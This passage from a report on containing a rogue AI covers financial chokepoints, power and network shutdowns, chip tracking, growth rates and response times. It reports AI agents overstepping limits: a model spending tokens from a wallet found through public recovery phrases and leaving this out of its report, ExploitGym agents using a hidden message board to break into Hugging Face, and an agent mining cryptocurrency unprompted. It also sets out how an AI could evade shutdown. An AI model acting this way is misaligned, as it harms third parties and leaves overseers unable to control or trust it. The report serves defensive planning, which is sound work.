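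The Binance freeze was fast partly because the exchange knew which wallets it had lost, the sums were enormous, and the issuers could watch the money move. A rogue AI's wallet might hold a few hundred dollars and would look like millions of others. An issuer can't freeze it until somebody supplies the address. The best source for the address is probably a compute provider that the AI has paid, so the financial chokepoint may not work without the compute one.

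Issuers can also freeze the wrong people. Daodu warns that a person who unknowingly accepts stolen tokens in a private trade may have their own address blacklisted. A rogue AI that hired freelancers or bought from small hosting companies would pass its tokens to innocent recipients, and an issuer that blacklisted addresses too readily would freeze theirs.

### What each measure does to an agent's budget

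Qu and colleagues sort agents into four levels of independence. At Level 1, the agent depends on a human sponsor, who can end it by shutting down the process or revoking its credentials. At Level 2, it controls its own money and its expected revenue covers its costs, but it still depends on a particular host or account. At Level 3, it can set up copies of itself elsewhere, and it persists if new copies appear faster than defenders take them down. At Level 4, it also revises its own strategies, tools and code, testing each change before adopting it, so it can adjust when a platform bans it or it loses a source of income.

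Financial levers most directly affect the step from Level 1 to Level 2, where the agent has to break even without its sponsor. The break-even condition, E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry, shows what each measure can achieve.

| Financial measure | Effect on the agent's budget |
|---|---|
| Blocking payments from customers or platforms to the agent | Lowers expected revenue, E[R] |
| Refusing the agent's payments to model sellers | Raises C_inf if it must turn to a dearer seller |
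| Refusing its payments to cloud companies and tool vendors | Raises C_cloud and C_tool in the same way |
| Identity checks at exchanges | Raise C_tx, since the agent needs costlier routes |
| Declining cards and transfers | Raises C_retry, since the agent spends model calls on failed attempts |
| Freezing a balance | Changes no term, but removes the agent's reserves |
| Payment monitoring | None, until somebody acts on the findings |

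Refusing a payment may stop the agent if it has no other seller. If it has one, the refusal only makes computing more expensive, and how much that matters depends on the agent's profit margin. Qu and colleagues give figures of $1.19 an hour for one system's earnings and $1 an hour for another's running costs. An agent with both would clear 19 cents an hour, and another 20 cents an hour in fees and failed payments would turn that profit into a loss. Small added costs could therefore be enough to stop an agent that depends on low-paid work, but they would hardly affect one that earned $50 an hour.

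A freeze works differently, because the inequality compares income with spending over a period and doesn't count savings. An agent that loses its balance but keeps earning may recover within days if it can pay its next bill. Savings matter to an agent with irregular income, which needs them to get through a bad week, and to one saving for a large purchase of compute. Qu and colleagues also point out that an agent can survive on a narrow line of work, or by running only when it makes money.

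Hijacked compute may bring C_inf and C_cloud down to nearly zero, which leaves payment blocking little to act on.

How the agent's copies organise their money also determines what a freeze can do. If they all share one wallet, whoever can freeze or empty it can hinder every copy at once, but if each copy has its own, defenders have to find every wallet. Developers who profit from their agents have a reason to set up a shared wallet. An AI that had escaped its developer would lack that reason, and separate wallets would protect it better.

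### Money that the agent did not earn

The formula counts all revenue, including stolen money. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI research model spent someone else's cryptocurrency on 26 June 2026. The model's task was to update a trading app and get its code running on Sepolia, a test version of Ethereum. Transactions there require fees in test tokens, and nobody had given the model any tokens or permission to spend them.

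The model first tried to get free tokens from services for developers. When that failed, it wrote a script that checked 362 wallet addresses linked to publicly known recovery phrases, which work as passwords, and found a wallet with enough tokens to cover the fees. According to its logs, the model considered whether it was allowed to use the wallet and decided it was, because the phrase was already public and the tokens were worth no money. It then completed the work but didn't mention the spending in its final report.

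The tokens had little real-world value, so the incident is better evidence of how the model behaved than of the harm an agent could do with money. The model tried to get round a missing payment by searching hundreds of wallets, and did not disclose the result. But it was still working on its assigned task, on OpenAI's systems, and did not resist being stopped.

OpenAI discovered the spending three months later, on 25 September, in an audit of earlier runs. No bank or exchange took part in the payment. The public record would have shown tokens leaving the wallet, but OpenAI learned who had spent them and why from the model's own logs. OpenAI has since blocked internet access in similar tests and extended its monitoring to all model activity.

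### Whether a wallet makes an agent independent

A wallet lets an AI agent pay without waiting for a person to approve each transaction, but conventional financial services can also allow this, and the operator can still switch off the agent's servers. Allen and colleagues list among the industry's misconceptions the claim, often made by companies that build these wallets, that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. They distinguish an agent's ability to act on its own judgement from its ability to resist tampering and shutdown, and argue that a wallet improves neither.

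The survey nevertheless has a section on "unstoppable autonomous agents". Someone might release such an agent deliberately, or an agent built for ordinary work might escape and copy itself. It could hold cryptocurrency wallets and social media accounts. If it ran on decentralised infrastructure, no single party would have the authority or ability to intervene. Allen and colleagues leave open how anyone could reliably find and stop it.

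These two positions are compatible. Money can't keep a machine running after the machine's owner turns it off, but it can pay for another one. Money therefore matters more to an agent that can already move between machines. A defender who can shut down every host doesn't need to freeze the agent's wallet.

Marino and Juels are more pessimistic, and argue that the ability to use cryptocurrency should itself count as a dangerous capability. They describe three new kinds of harm, from autonomy, anonymity and automaticity. Autonomy comes from payments and programs that nobody can halt or reverse. Anonymity makes it hard to trace harmful activity to a particular agent. Automaticity comes from smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that release payment once their conditions are met, which lets strangers deal with an agent without trusting it.

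Automatic payment affects containment most directly. Someone who rents out computing power through a smart contract gets paid automatically and may never learn that the customer is an AI. The seller no longer has the usual reasons to ask questions, such as the risk that the buyer won't pay.

The paper's evidence is mainly mishaps. One agent meant to tip somebody $100 in cryptocurrency and sent tokens worth $450,000. Attackers tricked another into handing over $100,000. These cases show how badly agents can handle money, which suggests a rogue AI might struggle to support itself, though newer models may be more careful. In a third case, closer to the concern here, researchers at Alibaba found that an agent they were developing had opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency, which nobody had asked it to do.

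Marino and Juels acknowledge that the properties they worry about are not absolute. Exchanges can identify customers, stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens, and the public record helps investigators. Ethereum's users once reversed transactions. Juels also co-edited the IC3 survey, so its warning about unstoppable agents should not count as independent confirmation of his earlier paper with Marino.

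Proposed defences include spending limits, wallets that need a second signature from a human, and human approval for unusual transactions. These have to be in place before an agent goes rogue. If an agent can spend from its employer's wallet only with a person's signature, it cannot empty that wallet when it goes rogue. It could still open a new wallet without these restrictions, but it would have to start with no money.

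Qu and colleagues consider what the law could do afterwards. Courts need someone to fine or order to pay compensation, and there may be no one if the agent is no longer connected to its developer. One option is to give the agent a limited legal status, comparable to a company's, so that people could sue it and the law could require it to carry insurance or post a bond. But developers could use this status to escape liability, so Qu and colleagues prefer to make the agent's funds seizable while keeping anyone who materially enabled or benefited from its deployment liable as well.

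A right to seize an agent's funds only helps if someone can carry out the seizure. A court can order a company to hand over the money if the agent holds stablecoins or uses an exchange, but if the agent holds bitcoin under its own key, there is no obvious party to order. A rogue AI would also ignore an insurance requirement. Making sponsors liable is the more useful half of the proposal against rogue AI, because sponsors have bank accounts and can be imprisoned.

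Regulators face a similar problem with services that run on blockchains. The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, advised in 2021 that people who control or sufficiently influence a decentralised finance service may count as its provider and have a provider's duties. Allen and colleagues ask who the operator would be if an agent funded, launched and ran such a service. If no human directs its transactions, it is unclear against whom regulators could enforce those duties.

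Qu and colleagues conclude that centralised control by cloud companies, platforms or governments affects how common self-funding agents are, but not whether they exist, because an agent can spread its work over several providers and countries, and its wallet makes it less dependent on any one sponsor. Their argument is about what is possible and isn't backed by measurements. Even if they are right, defenders may still be able to keep self-funding agents rare. That would be a considerable success against a swarm of weak agents, but worth much less against a single highly capable AI, since one exception would be enough for containment to fail.

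### What human crime suggests

Criminals have tested financial controls for decades, and the results look contradictory. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues studied the businesses behind spam email. They collected three months of spam, followed the links, and made more than 100 purchases of advertised drugs, fake luxury goods and software. Each purchase revealed which bank collected the money. Three banks handled the payments for 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

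Spammers could replace a web address or a server cheaply, because many companies sold them. A new bank was much harder to find, because few would serve such merchants and opening an account took time and involved checks by several parties.

In a follow-up, *Priceless* (2012), McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues examined what happened when brand owners and card networks used this weakness. An investigator would buy something, identify the seller's bank and complain through the card network, which could press the bank to close the account. Over two years of observation, this pressure worked best when it was sustained. Persistent complaints seriously damaged some sellers, while others adapted, for instance by screening their customers for investigators.

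Studies of money laundering are far more discouraging. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1% of the criminal money passing through the financial system, and probably about 0.2%. Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?*, concludes that the controls affect criminal finances by less than 0.1%, and that compliance costs businesses over a hundred times what authorities recover. Nobody knows how much criminal money there is, so these percentages are rough, and they leave out any crime that the controls deter. Even if they are ten times too low, criminals keep nearly all their money.

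The results differ because the criminals were doing different things. The spam merchants had to collect small card payments from thousands of ordinary people, who weren't going to learn a new way to pay just to buy cheap pills, so every sale passed through one of a few banks. Someone who already has money, by contrast, can choose when to move it and through whom, and needs only one route that works.

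Two large thefts show how many ways there are to move stolen money out of reach. North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, then quickly converted some of it and spread it over thousands of addresses on several blockchains, according to the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025). After the Binance theft, issuers froze a far larger share than the money-laundering studies would suggest, because much of the money was in stablecoins and everybody was looking for it, but the thieves still had billions left.

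Crypto exchanges are supposed to stop criminals from cashing out, but they sometimes fail. ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, found that accounts at Coinbase sent more than $700,000 to an address at Binance, another large exchange. The US Treasury has linked that address to a money launderer for the Sinaloa drug cartel.

While a rogue AI sells articles or programming to the public, it resembles the spam merchant, and the platforms and banks that pay it can cut off its income. Once it has savings in bitcoin, it resembles the launderer. Defenders can therefore expect more from blocking such an AI's income than from chasing its savings. This doesn't apply to an AI that trades cryptocurrency or steals, because it has no customers whose payments a bank could block.

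The spam studies also suggest a way to deal with a compute provider that refuses to check its customers. If it takes cards from the public, it depends on a bank and a card network, just as the spam merchants did. An investigator could rent a server, see which bank collects the money, and complain. The provider might switch to cryptocurrency and keep serving the AI, but it would lose the customers who pay by card. The prospect of that loss gives it a commercial reason to start checking its customers.

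## Cutting power, networks and hardware

If a compute provider won't act and nobody can block the payments, defenders can still act on the machines directly. Cutting the power stops a job even if it is encrypted, runs on a hijacked account or uses computing that a sponsor provides for free. It also stops everything else on the same machine, power feed or cable, so cutting off a larger area does more harm to bystanders.

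| Measure | Who can normally order it | What they need beforehand | What else stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting a server or building | Its owner or operator | A record of which machine runs which job, and staff who can reach it | Other customers' work there |
| Cutting power to a site | The operator, or the electricity company if a court or government orders it to | Control of the backup supply as well as the grid connection | Every service at the site, and perhaps neighbours on the same line |
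| Isolating a network region | Network operators, or a government with powers over them | A list of links to cut, and another way for responders to communicate | Online payments, internet calls and remotely controlled equipment |
| Disabling chips | The operator of the data centre | A register of chips and a tested way to turn them off | Lawful jobs on the same chips |
| Shutting down national infrastructure | National leaders | Stocks of food, water and medicine, and backup power for hospitals | Most of the economy |

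### From one server to a whole region

The owner of a server can unplug it without asking anyone. Cutting the power immediately stops the copy of the AI running on it, while unplugging only the network cable isolates the copy and preserves the evidence in the server's memory.

If an electricity company disconnects a whole data centre from the grid, its backup batteries and generators may keep it running for many hours. Some large sites also have their own power plants. Somebody has to shut down these supplies on site, which is easy if the operator helps but may otherwise require the police.

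Gruetzemacher suggests keeping a physical means of rapidly shutting down all large-scale power generation and distribution. It should be impossible to bypass by hacking alone, and restarting the power would require two people to authenticate in person. The same arrangement would suit a large AI data centre, where it would also prevent a single deceived employee from turning the machines back on.

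Legal authority is less clear for a site whose owner objects. American emergency powers over electricity are mainly meant to keep it flowing. The Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order measures to protect the grid once the president declares a grid security emergency, but it doesn't mention cutting off a customer because of the software that customer runs. The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close communications facilities after proclaiming a war or a threat of war. No one has tested whether an escaped AI would qualify.

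Isolating a region's network stops an AI from copying itself out and keeps the copies inside from coordinating with those elsewhere, but the copies inside keep running. The people trying to find them lose the same connections, so they need radios or separate lines tested in advance.

### Three classes of containment

Gruetzemacher sorts containment measures into three classes by how much they disrupt infrastructure. He also distinguishes adversarial incidents from accidental ones, in which many AI systems might interact too fast for people to oversee, even though none of them is trying to escape.

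| Class | Scale of disruption | Response to an adversarial AI | Response to an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One facility at most | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, deploying other AI against it | Automatic kill switches, confinement of software, human checkpoints |
| 1 | Significant limits on infrastructure | Dividing or shutting down networks, denying compute, international action | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing national networks, emergency compute controls |
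| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Cutting power and production despite catastrophic harm | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, cutting links between them |

Suspending accounts and unplugging one building belong in Class 0. Gruetzemacher expects a large jump from there to Class 1, because an AI that has spread beyond one data centre has probably spread to many. If defenders miss the chance to act at a single site, shutting down two or three more may therefore not be enough.

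Circuit breakers are suited to accidents because they trip automatically and reset quickly. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, electricity grids disconnect equipment when the frequency drifts, and nuclear reactors shut down when a reading passes a safety limit. Each breaker separates interacting systems on the assumption that the problem will then subside. Gruetzemacher adds that a breaker should fail safe, disconnecting the system if somebody tampers with it.

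A quick reset would be a mistake against an adversary, which could simply wait for the reset. Gruetzemacher therefore proposes escalating measures for adversarial incidents. Each step needs approval from a higher authority than the last and stays in place until someone has verified that the threat is gone. Class 2 requires extremely high confidence and approval at the highest political level. Leaders have had little practice at such decisions, although *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes crisis exercises that RAND, a US research institute, has run on a rogue AI attack.

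An operator may not know at first which kind of incident it is, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that he hasn't worked out how to tell. At a single facility, the operator can avoid the problem by letting a breaker trip automatically and treating the incident as adversarial until someone has ruled that out. A false alarm there would lose a few hours' work. On a national grid, false alarms could kill people, and an AI might deliberately trip the breaker to cause an outage. Gruetzemacher considers automatic triggers generally unsuitable for Class 2, except perhaps with extreme thresholds if the AI has already prevented people from giving orders.

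Gruetzemacher also proposes moving up a class when the damage from the incident is about as great as the damage the containment would cause. This makes sense for an accident whose effects are visible. If an AI is still spreading, defenders would also have to count the harm they expect it to do, or they would act only after containment had become harder. Gruetzemacher does weigh the harm from containment against the future threat when he discusses Class 2, but nobody has a reliable way to estimate that threat.

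### Tracking and disabling chips

Authorities can't inspect or switch off hardware they can't find. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assesses the tools governments would need to restrict AI worldwide. It rates each tool's technical readiness from "low" (no working prototype exists) to "high" (no technological obstacle remains).

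| Tool | Readiness in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments through makers and distributors | High |
| Inspecting data centres periodically or monitoring them continuously | High |
| Controls at the data centre, such as switches that disable chips | High |
| Concentrating AI chips in registered data centres | Medium |
| Location tracking built into the chips | Low |
| Usage controls built into the chips | Low |
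| Monitoring or restricting consumer hardware | Low |

The most mature tools rely on people and records. If governments required all large groups of AI chips to be in registered data centres, an inspector could switch off a rogue AI running in one, and any large unregistered site would be suspicious. Registration wouldn't show which site the AI was using, so the paper suggests tracing the AI's network address to physical hardware. This works best when the AI has spread to only a few data centres.

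Built-in location tracking has advanced since that assessment. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends a system based on pings, in which a server at a known place sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Because signals can't travel faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby, and replies to several servers narrow down its position. CSET concludes that this system, combined with physical inspections to follow up leads, is feasible at a significant cost but has serious shortcomings. The system was designed to catch smugglers. If a chip stops answering, investigators have a lead but still have to find the chip.

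Any register of chips that a government could compile would already miss many of them. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, with as much computing power as one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which would have to investigate any leads on missing chips, has very limited resources, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

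The main US proposal on chip location is the Chip Security Act, which was not yet law in mid-November 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March, according to the think tank American Compass. Its supporters then turned to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In June, Huizenga (2026), a member of Congress from Michigan, drafted an amendment to the bill that would start with an official assessment of possible tracking methods. In August, *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (Chalfant, 2026) reported that the act and two other chip measures were in the Senate's version. By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate's had cleared only a committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Negotiators expected to release a final text in December.

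The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for advanced chips that companies export or transfer within a foreign country. The department could choose pings, inspections or statements from companies. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a site could move its chips before inspectors arrive. The objection is a good one, and a sponsor could hide a rogue AI's hardware in the same way.

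The Semiconductor Industry Association called the chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster said that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips and a member of the association, privately told him it could implement them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia did not comment.

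Even if Congress passes the act, it will do little to stop a rogue AI directly. It doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States, and a location report doesn't show what a chip is running. The act wouldn't provide an off switch either. *The Chip Security Act*, by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, quotes a provision that nothing in the bill requires a kill switch or a geofence, which would disable a chip outside a permitted area. The group supports the bill and describes this provision as a ban on such devices, but the quoted wording only means that the law doesn't require them.

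A remote off switch in every AI chip would be risky to require, because a rogue AI that gained control of it could disable the computers of the people hunting it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* cites the Clipper chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access, in which a researcher found a major flaw in 1994. The off switch would be a far more valuable target. A switch on the wall of a registered data centre is slower to use but avoids this risk.

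### What the United States could do worldwide

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines what the US government could do alone and at short notice if a rogue AI spread around the world and threatened catastrophe. It excludes local measures such as cutting power to data centres, so its mostly pessimistic conclusions don't apply to them.

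One option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which a nuclear warhead produces when it explodes in space. The fastest part of the pulse induces high voltages in wires and can destroy the electronics connected to them. At the benchmark peak of 50,000 volts per metre, a one-centimetre antenna would pick up 500 volts.

Most machines would be exposed to much less than the electromagnetic pulse's peak strength. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce more than three-quarters of the peak over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States at that level would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150, with pauses for the atmosphere to recover. Walls also weaken the pulse. Metal siding without windows reduces it tenfold, and large computing facilities may have comparable protection. Nobody can know without trying it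 how much of the AI's hardware would fail.

The pulse might do more damage to electricity grids, cutting off power to people as well as the AI. Communications would fail too, and to other nuclear states the pulse would look like the start of a nuclear attack on them. An AI with shielded robots or stored backups might recover sooner than people did. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be viable, and that authorities who can identify specific targets would do better to cut power to a group of data centres or a region.

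He considers three ways to shut down the internet. One is for the companies that run its backbone to withdraw the routes that tell other networks where to send traffic. If they all did so at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But the US government would have to control almost all of these companies simultaneously, and most of them are probably outside the United States.

The domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, is more accessible to the US government. Twelve organisations operate its root servers, nine headquartered in the United States and three in allied countries. If those servers went down, stored copies of the directory would keep many connections working for a while, but most lookups would probably fail after a day. A capable AI could still connect by using the numerical addresses directly, though people would struggle without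 names.

Crews could instead disconnect cables and the exchange points where networks meet. There are more than 1,500 exchange points and over 600 active or planned undersea cables, but traffic is concentrated enough that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and important groups of cables could disrupt most of it. Private links and satellites would still carry some traffic. Vermeer judges that crews could not physically cut every connection quickly enough to be useful.

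An internet shutdown would interfere with banks, emergency services, traffic control, military operations and the control systems of other infrastructure. At best, it would slow the AI's spread and coordination. Existing copies would keep running, and people would have to remove them without the internet. Vermeer thinks attacks on routing or the domain name system might be feasible for a time, but doubts that they would stop a highly capable AI. Gruetzemacher notes that defenders may not need a complete shutdown to disrupt the AI, though it would probably continue to spread.

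Vermeer's remaining option is to release specialised AI tools. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto computers and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer" would search for the rogue AI and delete it. Both would break into other people's machines, and digital vermin would slow lawful work on those machines. Either tool might also escape control. A built-in off switch is meant to guard against that, but it would give the rogue AI something to attack.

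A hunter/killer AI constrained tightly enough to be trusted might be too limited to defeat the rogue AI. However, its operators could give it entire data centres, a considerable advantage over a rogue AI that had to scavenge for compute. Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than a pulse or an internet shutdown, but they are highly speculative, and he gives no test results for any of them.

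### The case for electricity, and where it fails

Electricity is the most general physical chokepoint because every active copy uses power, even one that can work for a while without a network. Gruetzemacher argues that defenders should rely on such physical limits because even a superintelligent system can't get around them. A manually operated switch also works when the defender doesn't know what a chip is computing.

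Large AI sites are hard to hide from an electricity company. A site with 100,000 AI chips draws well over 100 megawatts, so it needs a large grid connection or a power plant. An AI that required such a site for each copy would be vulnerable to a power cut, no matter who owned the hardware.

Many models can run on a much smaller installation. A server with eight advanced chips uses roughly 10 to 15 kilowatts, not much more than a home charger for an electric car, and would not stand out in an office building. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* describes shutting down an AI confined to data centres as relatively straightforward, but leaves open whether anyone could shut down one that had spread widely across personal computers. It lists electromagnetic weapons, pervasive cyber weapons and shutting down parts of the electricity grid as subjects for research. A short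 blackout would stop heating and lifts immediately, but laptops would keep running on their batteries.

Governments could extend monitoring to consumer hardware or limit sales of powerful gaming chips. According to the paper, this will hopefully be unnecessary unless dangerous models have already spread or need very little compute. Better algorithms are steadily reducing the compute required for a given ability, so electricity controls on large sites will become less effective against models as capable as today's. These controls may remain useful against the most capable models at any given time, since developers tend to use the extra efficiency to build stronger systems.

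### When the power comes back

Any saved weights remain on disk after a power cut, so anyone with access, or a program set to run when the machine starts, can relaunch the AI. Gruetzemacher therefore separates containment, which stops the incident, from threat neutralisation, which removes the AI before people lift the restrictions. Without neutralisation, defenders would face the same threat again despite the disruption of the shutdown.

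An AI that expected a shutdown could prepare for one. In Gruetzemacher's example, it stores its weights across many consumer devices and leaves behind a small program that restarts it once the restrictions ease. It would run slowly on such hardware, if at all, but it could learn from its failed attempt. This would require careful planning and access to a great many devices, and he presents it as a possibility that defenders should prepare for.

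Some precautions for restoring power are simple. If defenders cut the power but left the network connected, they could disconnect the network before turning the power back on, so that copies of the AI couldn't reach one another when they restarted. Data centres could restart in a "safe mode" that runs only diagnostic software until staff have checked the machines. Gruetzemacher, who reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication, would also use hunter/killer tools at this stage. These tools act too slowly to contain an emergency, but they might find remnants of the AI that people miss.

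Checking computers can't prove that every copy of the AI is gone, because one could survive on a single hidden disk. Gruetzemacher thinks the surest option is replacing the network and computing equipment, which would give almost complete confidence that no copy survives. He doubts that anybody would do this unless the damage had approached an existential scale. Chip factories would need years to replace the world's AI hardware, and new machines would be no safer if their owners connected them to old devices or restored infected backups.

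Governments could instead keep some restrictions in place indefinitely, for example by restoring electricity while leaving networks and consumer devices disconnected. Recovery could then begin, and the AI might remain contained. However, even a few days' outage could cause severe shortages, because supply chains depend on digital systems, and the harm would grow every week. A contained AI would probably stay quiet, so people would see the harm from the restrictions but no sign of the threat that justified them.

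A narrower restriction might be sustainable. If the rogue AI needs advanced chips to be dangerous, governments could restore ordinary networks and keep only the large AI data centres offline, or reopen them one at a time under inspection. Businesses that rely on AI would suffer, but hospitals, shops and banks could use their ordinary computers. A dormant copy on a home computer would then have few advanced chips to run on. This wouldn't work if the AI could operate as a swarm of weak agents on consumer hardware, or if it could reach chips that no government had registered.

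Developers could make that restriction more effective by building models that run only on particular hardware, so that stored weights would be hard to use elsewhere. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* rates this technique's readiness as low, and developers would have to apply it before a model escaped.

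## Fast takeover and slow, hidden growth

A control that takes 12 hours may be quick enough for one rogue AI and far too slow for another. The difference is how much the AI grows before defenders act. If its copies multiply at a steady rate, a simple formula gives the number that defenders will face:

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/d)

N0 is the number of copies running when the clock starts, t is the time since then, and d is the doubling time.

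Suppose the number of copies of a rogue AI doubles every 6 hours. If a compute provider takes 12 hours to suspend the AI's accounts, there will be four times as many copies by then. A bank that files a report after 30 days will be far too late, because 30 days is 120 doubling periods. Ten copies would pass a million in just over four days, and growth would stop only when the AI ran out of hardware it could use. If the number of copies doubles every 60 days instead, it will have grown only about 1.4 times when the bank files its report.

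Solving the formula for t gives defenders a deadline. If they can remove at most M copies at once, they must act within

t = d × log2(M / N0)

If an AI starts with ten copies and defenders can remove at most 1,000, they have about 40 hours to stop it when the number of copies doubles every 6 hours, and 13 months when it doubles every 60 days. Acting six hours sooner halves the number of copies in the fast case and lowers it by about 0.3% in the slow one.

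Both doubling times are only illustrations. Nobody has measured how fast an escaped AI grows, and the rate would probably vary. An AI might stall for weeks at an identity check and then find a cluster with room for thousands of copies.

### How long each lever takes

The delay is the time it takes to notice the AI, decide to act, and carry out the decision. The compute figures in this table come mostly from the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The government figures are rough estimates.

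| Lever | Detection | Decision | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | About two days at Hugging Face, 11 at OpenAI | About a day at OpenAI in July, 30 minutes under its new rule | Minutes for one account, days for every copy at a large company |
| Payment blocking | Seconds if an automatic rule catches the payment, otherwise no fixed limit | Seconds for an automatic rule, under an hour for the Binance freezes, probably days for a court order | Seconds for a card, minutes for a stablecoin |
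| Payment monitoring | Probably weeks or months | Up to 30 days to file a US report, or 60 without a suspect | Nothing stops until somebody else acts |
| Physical | Depends on a warning from somebody else | Minutes for an owner, probably days for a government | Minutes for a server, many hours for a site with backup power |

Blocking payments is the fastest measure to carry out, but it can start only once someone can identify the AI's card or wallet, as Binance could identify the wallets it had lost.

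US banks normally have 30 calendar days to file a suspicious-activity report, counted from when they first detect facts that may justify one. If they can't identify a suspect, they may take up to 60 days. They must also telephone law enforcement about anything that needs immediate attention, such as ongoing money laundering, so a bank could report an urgent case the same day.

The duty generally applies only to suspicious transactions that total at least $5,000. An AI spending $75 a day, the figure Bollinger and colleagues give for a highly active agent's model calls, would take more than two months to reach that threshold.

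Britain's system allows suspicious payments to be held as well as reported. A bank that suspects it is handling criminal property can ask the National Crime Agency for consent to proceed. The agency has seven working days to refuse, and a refusal blocks the payment for another 31 days. This might work against an AI that steals, but money from honest freelance work isn't criminal property.

### The Hugging Face break-in

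On 7 July 2026 OpenAI restarted a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym and launched tens of thousands of agents. Each agent had to break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Some of the tasks were probably impossible, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

OpenAI later gave three outside researchers six days on its premises to study what happened next. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the events from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged.

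The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they shared a server that supplied software packages. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task began leaving messages there in folder names. Other agents found them and replied, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had used this message board.

They soon worked out how to generate the flag for any task, but wrongly believed that the scoring software would check how they had obtained it. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Many recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

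| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and shares them |
| 11 July, about 04:40 | An agent uploads a malicious dataset that makes a Hugging Face server reveal its own files |
| 11 July, about 16:00 | An agent runs its own commands on a Hugging Face machine |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | A large share of the agents stop at the same moment |
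| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the rest |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and begins containment |

OpenAI says the agents took less than 13 hours to go from running commands on one machine to having administrative access across several of Hugging Face's clusters.

The group grew as more agents found the board, not by copying itself, and OpenAI had started every one of them. Growth was uneven, with 53 agents posting in the first three hours and only 76 in the first six. A rogue group might therefore expand by recruiting agents that somebody else is already running and paying for. The doubling formula is a poor guide to that kind of growth, which is limited by the number of agents the group can reach.

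Hugging Face detected the attack itself. Its security software used language models to sort alerts, and comparing the alerts exposed the intrusion, SecurityBrief UK reports. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the attacker as an autonomous agent system and credits the company's own AI with much of the detection and analysis. The company revoked the stolen credentials and contacted Modal, a cloud company, to shut the agents out of a customer's machine they had hijacked. Some of the remaining agents waited after noting that their keys no longer worked.

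The lockout came about two days after the first malicious upload. Most of the activity had ended by then, because many agents stopped at once on 12 July, including all 11 that the investigators identified as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why they stopped. They think an outside process probably killed them, because the agents had not discussed running out of budget together. Hugging Face's response time might look worse if the agents had kept running.

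OpenAI had several warnings and could have stopped the agents at the source. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported suspicious scanning, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. After agents overloaded the package server on 4 July, OpenAI took the server offline and rebuilt it, but the leaders of that response did not realize how important the message board was. The tests resumed two days after the investigation began.

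Detection had therefore at least partly worked weeks before the attack. The failure was in interpreting the evidence and passing it to people who could act.

OpenAI moved much faster after the alert on 19 July. Early on 20 July, responders disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July the company had locked down the weights of the model family mainly responsible, but on 29 July it found another version still running. Earlier cleanup had also been incomplete, which allowed agents running a different model to find signing keys on 19 July that earlier agents had left in storage and use them to regain administrator access.

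Payment controls would probably have made no difference, because the agents paid for nothing. They used OpenAI's own hardware, exposed credentials, a hijacked machine and public web services. This is an inference from the sequence of events, because the investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards from their review. The hijacking might have raised the machine owner's bill, but a monthly bill would have arrived well after the attack.

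The account of the agents' motives is somewhat uncertain because the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse most of the transcripts, and they could not rule out that it misled them. The main dates are more reliable because Hugging Face and OpenAI kept their own records.

### Shutdown without waiting for people

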